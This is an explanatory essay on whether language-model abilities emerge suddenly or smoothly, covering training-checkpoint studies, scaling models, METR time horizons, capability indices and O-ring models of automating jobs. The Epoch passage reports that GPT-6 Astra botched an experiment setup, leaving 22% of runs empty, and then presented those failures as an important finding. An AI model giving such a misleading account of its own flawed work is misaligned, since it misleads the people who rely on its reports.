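Researchers can save copies of a language model throughout its training and test each one. The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. Its training loss measures how badly it predicts, and usually falls smoothly as the model's size or the amount of training text increases. Researchers disagree about whether its knowledge and skills grow as smoothly.

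### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It concluded that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. In arithmetic, a prominent example, small models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family got almost no long sums right, while the largest got many.

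A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If errors in different digits are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^5, as in a conjunctive task that needs five facts. In the table, the loss on each digit starts at 1.6 and halves with each tenfold increase in model size, and p = e^(−loss).

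| Parameters | Chance of getting one digit right | Average digits right (of 5) | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

The number of correct digits rises from the start, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 50 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, so the test would not detect its slight ability.

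Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models seemed to acquire multiplication and addition suddenly when only a perfect answer counted. When the researchers counted how many digits they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. More test questions also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

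This explains how smooth learning can look sudden, but it doesn't make a nearly correct sum useful. The smooth scores describe the learning curve, and the all-or-nothing scores may be a better guide to the usefulness curve.

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the critique hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still described abrupt improvements on particular tasks. Some tasks do have a strict minimum. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a certain number of layers.

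Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remained under smoother scoring. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested saved copies on 12 tasks. On four of the tasks, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. At that loss, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%. On exam questions with four options, models with a loss above 2.2 got about a quarter right, and they also did no better than guessing when scored on the probability they gave to the right option. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one with the same loss.

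Two of the four tasks with the same threshold were similar sets of exams in English and Chinese, and the other two were the same kind of mathematical word problem in those languages. They are therefore weak evidence that many abilities appear together. Du and colleagues tried smoother scoring only on the exams, so all-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the delay in mathematics. On the other eight tasks, which included trivia, common sense and reading comprehension, the models improved smoothly from the beginning, so a model that was still guessing on the exams could already answer some factual questions.

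### How many jumps make a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues supposed that knowledge comes in discrete chunks and that a model learns the most frequently used chunks first. They showed that such a model could learn every skill suddenly and still improve smoothly overall.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states the assumptions compactly. Each token requires exactly one skill, and the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive number. A model that has learned the n most common skills still does badly on tokens that need the rest. The combined frequency of those skills is proportional to

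Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α) / α

So the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks smoothly, in proportion to n^(−α). If α is 0.5, the 11th skill removes about 4% of the remaining loss, the 101st about 0.5% and the 1,001st about 0.05%. Someone watching only the loss would soon see no jumps, even though the model had gained each skill in a single step.

By the same reasoning, if every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the number of skills learned from an amount of text D is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the removable loss is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). However, the text has to be new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that rereading the same text doesn't supply rare skills that were missing from it.

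The curve is smooth because some skills are much more common than others. If predicting text required a thousand skills equally often, and they were equally hard, a model would tend to learn them at around the same time, and its overall performance would jump. So whether overall knowledge arrives suddenly depends more on how far apart the skills appear than on how suddenly each one does.

Michaud and colleagues found support for their model in artificial datasets and, more tentatively, in real language models. They used a language model's internal signals to sort its behaviour into skills, and the frequencies of those skills roughly followed the predicted pattern. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar pattern of frequencies from a percolation model, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel rather than finishing one before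 starting another. Overall performance would still improve smoothly in that case.

The quantization model usually treats skills as independent, though, so it leaves out the connections that the interconnected-knowledge argument is about. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) includes these connections. It describes experiments in which transformers trained on an artificial language suddenly began to improve on narrower tasks once they had learned the language's underlying structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the general idea by treating each regularity in the language as a node and linking regularities that can combine. In this model, an ability appears when enough learned regularities join into one large cluster.

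Interconnection could plausibly cause a jump in this way. But researchers designed the language to have this structure, and the jump is in tasks that depend on it. As the earlier percolation examples showed, a large cluster can also form when a system knows only a small share of densely connected facts.

### A plateau before the facts

Exams and arithmetic problems test other abilities along with knowledge. To isolate knowledge, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented people for *How do language models learn facts?*, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They described each person in many differently worded sentences, trained a small transformer on some of the sentences, and tested it on wordings it hadn't seen for that person.

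The model learned in three phases. It quickly picked up general patterns, such as how often each city appeared as a birthplace. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the best level possible from these patterns alone. Finally, it began to learn which facts belonged to which person. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, because with more people, each one appeared less often in training.

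During the plateau, the model was developing a way to look facts up. To predict a person's employer, it had to learn to use the person's name rather than the surrounding words. A plateau followed by rapid learning resembles premise 4 of the interconnected-knowledge argument, which holds that a system learns little until it already knows a lot. But these facts were unconnected, so knowing where one person was born did not help the model work out where anyone worked.

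Zucchet and colleagues tested this using attention patterns, which determine how much a transformer uses each earlier token when it makes a prediction. They took the patterns from a model that had passed the plateau and used them in a new model that was otherwise untrained. The plateau disappeared, even though the new model knew none of the facts. So the threshold here was acquiring a narrow mechanism for recalling facts about named people, and after the model acquired it, knowledge still accumulated gradually.

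The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as they do in real text. The model could develop its lookup mechanism on the famous people and then apply it to the obscure ones. However, it learned about the obscure people more slowly afterward.

A model can accumulate partial knowledge while its accuracy stays flat. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar delay in models trained on biographies. During the plateau, the models had finished learning the sentence patterns but had only started to learn about the people. A correct answer required both, so accuracy didn't rise until the models had learned enough about the people, and then it rose sharply.

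### Facts that compete for space

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found much sharper thresholds when they mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. They counted a fact as memorised if a model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words. In one experiment, they trained models with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including 1.28 million biographies. The models memorised almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but 80% of them when biographies made up 40%.

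More training didn't necessarily help. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 20% of its training text, even after it had been trained on each one about 3,000 times. Removing some of the biographies helped a 410-million-parameter model, which got about 40% of the facts right when trained on 56% of them and almost none when trained on 62.5%.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited storage. Training favours whatever reduces the loss most per unit of storage. For biographies, that reduction is the same for each one and depends on how often they appear in the training data. For web text, it shrinks as the model stores more. A small model therefore reduces the loss most by storing only web text. Above a certain size, storing biographies reduces the loss more than storing further web text, so the additional space goes to biographies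 until the model has stored them all.

Let M be the model's capacity, and suppose the loss on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α). The return from extra capacity for web text is then proportional to M^(−α−1). If biographies make up a share r of the text and each fact has a frequency p within them, the return from storing a fact is roughly proportional to r × p. The returns are equal when

M ∝ (1 / (r × p))^(1/(α+1))

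The language model learns the biographies together because they are all equally common and equally difficult, which is the exception noted in the quantization model. The biographies have nothing to do with each other, so although the experiment shows a jump across a large body of knowledge, understanding doesn't explain the jump.

Models gain knowledge more gradually when facts differ in frequency. Gu and colleagues made some invented people appear much more often than others and found that each model learned facts above a certain frequency and missed the rarer ones. A model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The researchers found a broadly similar pattern in three families of public models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, when they asked about subjects whose Wikipedia pages varied in popularity. They expect jumps to be less apparent in varied real-world text, although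 a particular fact may still have a threshold. So as models grow, they should learn facts roughly in order of popularity, starting with those about famous people.

### The part that luck plays

Most graphs of emergent abilities show only one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

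At many sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The two groups remained distinct under smoother scoring, so the gap between individual models was real. But the share of models that succeeded generally rose gradually with size. One exception was an abrupt change between two and three layers, which suggests that the task needs a minimum depth. A graph with one model per size can therefore show a sudden gain where the chance of success has increased only a little.

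Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from mathematics to law. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the last part of each, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The failing copies couldn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer, so much of this jump came from learning the format rather than law or mathematics. Format doesn't explain all such thresholds, though. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models improved steadily from the start on a reading test with a similar format to the exams.

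More recent work shows that luck matters during training as well. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia models, which come with many copies saved during training. They used ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with at least 160 million parameters eventually learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds.

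In each successful model, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The model had just learned attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens it uses. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred 16 of these patterns to the copy from just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability at once. As in the experiment with invented people, the model lacked a mechanism rather than facts.

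Another experiment trained a transformer on a task with 16 parts. Given 16 binary digits, the model had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. It learned each rule suddenly, but it learned them at different times and in a different order with each random seed. The rules were equally common and equally hard, so in this case the timing differed only by chance.

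Sudden changes can still be predictable. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) models the appearance of an ability with a formula based on nucleation, the process by which crystals start to form. The researchers fitted the formula to five Pythia models and then, keeping its constants fixed, predicted when six other Pythia models would learn induction, the skill of continuing a pattern that has appeared before. The median error was 5%. Someone tracking these models would have had good warning of the jump, but the test covered only one skill and one family of models.

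### Do the skills jump together?

None of these experiments supports the interconnected-knowledge argument. To do so, an experiment would have to show many different skills and areas of knowledge appearing at about the same time because each depends on the others. Saved copies of a model from a single training run are better evidence than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that impressed Yudkowsky, because they show the order in which abilities appear.

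*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) looked for this order with 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a word, making it plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. The researchers tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points in the first trillion tokens of training. They recorded when each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

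The models acquired the skills at different times but in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple changes to text and word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Across all pairs of models, the average correlation between their orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The orders were mostly similar even for models trained on very different text.

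Skills did depend on each other. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a model learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it learned the combined task before one of the parts, and in only three before both. But models learned these dependent skills in sequence rather than in one large jump. A model that couldn't yet translate could already copy words and put them in the plural, and it built on those abilities later.

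The study is limited because Liu and colleagues measured when a skill passed a fixed mark, not how sharply it rose. When they instead measured when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the order of skills was much less consistent across models. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, so the results can't rule out a joint jump in harder skills in much larger ones. However, the researchers could use a model's progress on other tasks, and the similarity of its internal activity across tasks, to predict much of its progress on a combined task they had left out.

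Models also learn individual facts at different points in training. *LensLapse* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring models during training, reports that one model completed a simple line of code at step 1,000, answered one question with "Tokyo" at step 8,000 and answered another with "Washington" at step 32,000. Models can also lose facts they have learned. A model with 160 million parameters gave "Paris" as its first choice for the location of the Eiffel Tower at step 32,000, but by step 143,000 that answer had fallen to third place. Two smaller models never learned the tower's location.

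A language model can learn to use a single fact in some kinds of question before others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that one model could use its facts to complete sentences and fill in blanks by training step 70,000, to answer open questions by step 85,000 and to answer ordinary multiple-choice questions by step 99,000. It could not answer negated multiple-choice questions until step 868,000, and it took longer still to judge whether a statement was true. When the model could use a fact in one format, it often could not yet use it in others. The share of facts that had also become available by the expected time ranged from 32% for completing sentences to 72% for ordinary multiple choice.

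This separation between ways of using a fact seems to be common. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models learn to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, in an order that is consistent across model families and sizes. It also cites earlier work in which additional training on statements of the form "A is B" didn't teach models that "B is A". If every fact were connected to every other, a model should at least connect a fact with its reverse. These models' knowledge was far less interconnected than the argument assumes, at least in the form that training first gave it.

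Some skills seem to develop gradually. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows how models learn word forms. Pythia models started to improve before 100 million training tokens and levelled off somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion, when they preferred the right form by a factor of at least 30. So this fairly narrow kind of knowledge developed over a more than tenfold increase in training data.

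Evidence from a single model even points away from interconnection as the cause of jumps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examines when, during training, information about a text becomes detectable in a model's internal activity. Distinctions that depended on a single word, such as whether an adjective was positive or negative, appeared suddenly. Syntax, and distinctions that required combining several words, appeared gradually. The proposed explanation is that a network can learn a word's significance all at once but must learn relationships between words gradually. This is a hypothesis from one training run, but if interconnected knowledge caused jumps, one would expect the opposite pattern.

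The training text also affects when jumps occur. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare things. In controlled experiments, changing the mixture of training data changed which phases appeared and when. The same phases occurred in models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text. A developer might therefore be able to bring a jump forward or delay it by changing the training data, without making the model larger.

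Even if a model improves smoothly overall, it could gain a dangerous skill suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, warns that testing copies saved during training offers only limited assurance about the finished model. An ability absent from the last copy tested could appear after a little more training, even if the loss has barely changed.

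## Were AI systems with partial understanding useful?

The language models of 2019 to 2022 misunderstood a great deal, so demand for them tests premise 3, that a system which misunderstands most of what it encounters is of little use. If the premise is true, hardly anyone should have wanted them.

### What people did with early models

GPT-2's stories stopped making sense within a few paragraphs. Even so, in 2019 a company called TabNine used it to suggest completions for lines of code, and a student used it to run AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. A bad suggestion did very little harm in either case. GPT-3 had more customers. OpenAI announced in March 2021 that over 300 applications were using it and that it was producing about 4.5 billion words a day. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3, went on sale in 2022 for $10 a month, although programmers accepted only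 about a quarter of its suggestions.

People will pay for a tool like that because rejecting a suggestion takes only a moment. Suppose checking an AI's work takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the task by hand, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If failed work saves nothing, the person spends c on checking and, with probability 1 − p, does the whole task as well. The AI saves time when

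c + (1 − p) < 1, or p > c

A suggestion that takes 5% as long to read as to write saves time on average if it is right in more than 5% of cases, while a legal opinion that takes 90% as long to check as to write must be right in more than 90%. Each task therefore has its own threshold, and a system that is usually wrong can still meet the lowest ones. This assumes the person catches every mistake, which is optimistic.

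Revenue shows a much clearer break, between 2022 and 2023. The Information reported that OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Revenue therefore grew about seventyfold from 2022 to 2023 and then roughly tripled each year, although the 2022 figure is a full year's sales and isn't strictly comparable with the annualised rates.

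That step followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its first model belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, and developers had been able to pay to use closely related models for months. The big change was that anyone could now use one for free in a chat window. GPT-4 arrived four months later and must account for some of the growth, so we can't tell from revenue how much was due to better understanding. Falling prices make it even harder to tell. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

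### Time horizons and the capabilities index

Two other measures describe the models themselves more directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures.

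The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | 113 (2023 version) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5 minutes | 126 |
| o3 | 2025 | about 2 hours | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 150 |
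| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 155 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | 166 |

The GPT-2 figure appears in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and those for GPT-3 to GPT-4 come from METR's original estimates. The time horizon grew from GPT-2's 2 seconds to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in six and a half years, doubling 12 times, or once every six and a half months. GPT-4's horizon was more than eight times as long as that of GPT-3.5, released about a year earlier. That growth was unusually quick, but it followed a slow period. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every seven months on average, so neither model stands out as a large jump.

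The pace has picked up since. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and the exponential trend hasn't broken. In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The working week in Faisal's title is close to 40 hours, so progress was faster than expected, but the trend had made it foreseeable.

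These numbers are too rough to rule out modest jumps. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Doubling the horizon also doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A steadily improving model would pass through that range quickly, so its horizon would appear to jump. The best models' horizons were in this range in 2023 and 2024.

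Epoch's index starts in February 2023, too late to show a jump at GPT-3, but GPT-4 stands out on it. It scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 16 more than Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out a month before it. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. The best models of its type later gained about six points a year. At that rate, 13 points is a little over two years of progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a large discontinuity. The margin is uncertain, since the 90% intervals are around ten points wide and a second version of GPT-4 scored only 122.

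The leading score on the index has also risen faster since September 2024, at 14 points a year. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration around that time in three of four measures. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Reasoning models differ from earlier models mainly in how developers train them to solve problems, rather than in how many facts they know, so their success is poor evidence for a threshold in knowledge.

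The most dramatic jump came on a single test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. The conditions differed, because OpenAI's set-up preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and MindStudio points out that the older models didn't have this advantage. But average ability rose at its usual speed over the same period, with Epoch's index going from 159 for GPT-5.5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, about half a year's progress at the recent rate.

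Smooth benchmark trends can still overstate how useful a model is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically.

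### An uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means that a model matches a well-educated adult on all ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
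| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

At least on this scale, the share of general knowledge a system has is very different from its overall ability. GPT-4 already had most of the general knowledge of an educated adult but scored only 27, and only one of the 30 points that GPT-5 added came from general knowledge.

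Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that their own total score can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be like a person with amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this with a score that penalises uneven abilities, using an adjustable exponent like the r in the general formula for usefulness given earlier. At r = 1, GPT-5 scores 57% and GPT-4 scores 27%, the same as their original totals. At r = 0.5, they score 49% and 15%. At r = 0 or below, both score zero because each has a zero for memory, so GPT-5 would have been useless if usefulness depended that strictly on the weakest ability.

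AI systems with partial understanding were useful, partly because people found ways to work around what the systems lacked. People paste the relevant documents into every conversation to make up for the lack of lasting memory, and attach a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them brittle, especially in work that builds up over days or weeks. They do work for many shorter jobs.

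By August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues hadn't added scores for any newer model, but the weakness in memory doesn't seem to have gone away. In July, Epoch AI introduced a test based on a complex board game and found that AI systems struggled to improve at the game with experience. In November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and that its gaps were no longer simple errors and were harder to describe. Models of similar overall ability also have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 for software engineering.

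A half-competent system can be more useful if its successes are concentrated in certain tasks. According to METR, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has learned which tasks it reliably completes can delegate those with some confidence. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task, the user would have to check all of its work.

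### A failed prediction, or a threshold already passed?

On the simplest reading of this record, the prediction failed. GPT-3 had paying users despite constant misunderstandings, and less knowledgeable programs had been filtering spam and translating web pages for years before it. On this reading, usefulness grew along with ability, without a long period in which systems were useless.

A believer in the threshold can answer that these models weren't really ignorant. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on some 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, so perhaps it or GPT-4 was the first system to hold most common knowledge, and the sudden change that people felt in those years was the threshold being crossed, as predicted. Spam filters aren't evidence against this view, because they were never general. OpenAI's revenue also fits the view quite well, since its 2022 revenue was about 0.14% of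 its annualised revenue three years later, which one could fairly call near zero.

If usefulness depended on crossing a knowledge threshold, a system above it should already have most of its usefulness. GPT-4 already had eight of the ten points for general knowledge, but most of the growth in usefulness came later. OpenAI's revenue rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and the longest time horizon went from five minutes to a working week. If GPT-4 had crossed a threshold, that brought only a small part of what AI systems are now worth. The claim would then be that a system needs a certain amount of knowledge before people will talk to it, which is much weaker than the original.

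Researchers could help settle this by giving GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some models of intermediate size the same chat training and interface, then measuring how much time each saves the same group of workers. If the savings stayed near zero and then jumped at one model, that would strongly support the threshold reading. If they rose throughout, the jump in revenue would look like an effect of the chat interface. This experiment gets harder to run every year. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available or, like GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software around them.

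A cleaner experiment would vary only knowledge. Developers could train otherwise identical models on text with progressively more facts removed, and compare how well the models did real work. They would need to test both removing whole subjects and removing facts at random. If knowledge of each subject depends on knowledge of all the others, a model trained without any text about law should also be noticeably worse at cooking. If only random gaps seriously hurt performance, knowledge is interdependent within subjects but not between them, and a system could become useful one subject at a time.

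### Replacing a worker

A narrower version of the claim has held up much better. In this version, an AI can help with a job when it has only some of the necessary skills, but can replace the worker only when it has all of them and all are reliable.

Economists have a standard model for work of this kind. In "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993), Michael Kremer considered products that one bad component can ruin. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. If a job has n tasks and qᵢ is the quality of the work on task i, from 0 to 1, the expected output is proportional to

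q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

This is the formula for a conjunctive task, applied to skills instead of facts. A worker who does each of 20 tasks correctly 95% of the time gets the whole job right only 36% of the time. That rises to 82% at 99% accuracy per task, and to 98% at 99.9%. Improvements that hardly show up on a test of single tasks can therefore determine whether an employer can leave a system to work alone.

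Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far current models are from that kind of reliability. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A model passed a family only if it answered all four versions correctly on each of four tries, and the five passed an average of 86% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91% of the questions correctly on a single try but passed 63% of the families.

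These drops are smaller than the O-ring formula predicts. If every try had the same independent chance of failure, GPT-6.2 Astra would have fallen to 70% over 16 tries and Claude Opus 5.5 to 23%. Models do better than this because they often fail the same question repeatedly and get the others right every time. Those failures are hard to predict, since a model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other versions.

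The test makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had already dropped those that more than a quarter of volunteers failed. At that accuracy, someone answering four questions would get all four right only 68% of the time, if the errors were independent. Offices don't expect perfect workers, and colleagues, deadlines and second drafts catch most mistakes before they do harm.

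Epoch AI tried a more realistic test, using work its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

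In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and had trouble identifying the findings that mattered.

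So a model can meet four-fifths of the requirements and still replace nobody. But each task has its own threshold, and Epoch's staff benefit whenever a model passes one. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

AI systems with partial understanding are useful because people do the remaining tasks, which is the usual reply to the O-ring argument. Suppose a job has 20 tasks of equal length, and an AI does each of 18 tasks correctly 99% of the time but each of the other two only half the time. Alone, it gets the whole job right 21% of the time. If a person with 99% accuracy takes over the two hard tasks, the success rate rises to 82%, and the person spends a tenth of the time the job used to take, plus any time needed for checking. If an AI handles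 a share s of the work, each hour of human labour produces 1 / (1 − s) times as much as before, which is ten times as much at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. The gains grow fastest near full automation, but automating half the work already doubles what each hour of labour produces.

Bank tellers are a well-known example. American banks installed some 300,000 more cash machines between 1995 and 2010. The economist David Autor noted in "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" (2015) that the number of tellers still grew slightly from 1980 to 2010. Machines took over most of the work of counting cash, and tellers spent more time advising customers and selling them other services.

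People also seem to do well where current models fail. Of the models' wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, 73% were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Their human volunteers did best on those questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, where the models rarely failed. A person and a model working together could correct most of each other's mistakes, if each deferred to the other on the right questions.

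A person can't easily supply just the judgment an AI system lacks, because correcting a research plan requires first understanding the whole project. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its researchers considered none of them useful. Employers may also wait until they can automate several tasks together, so automation could come in a few large steps even if the machines improve smoothly. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's "O-Ring Automation" (2026) argues that a worker relieved of some tasks has more time for the rest and does them better, which raises the standard a machine must meet to take over the remaining tasks.

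Some work can't be divided between an AI and a person. A lorry that drives itself for 99% of a journey, but may need help at any moment, still has to carry a driver. The haulage company saves nothing on wages until the last 1% is reliable, or until one person in a control room can look after several lorries at once.

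## Does generality come from a single core mechanism?

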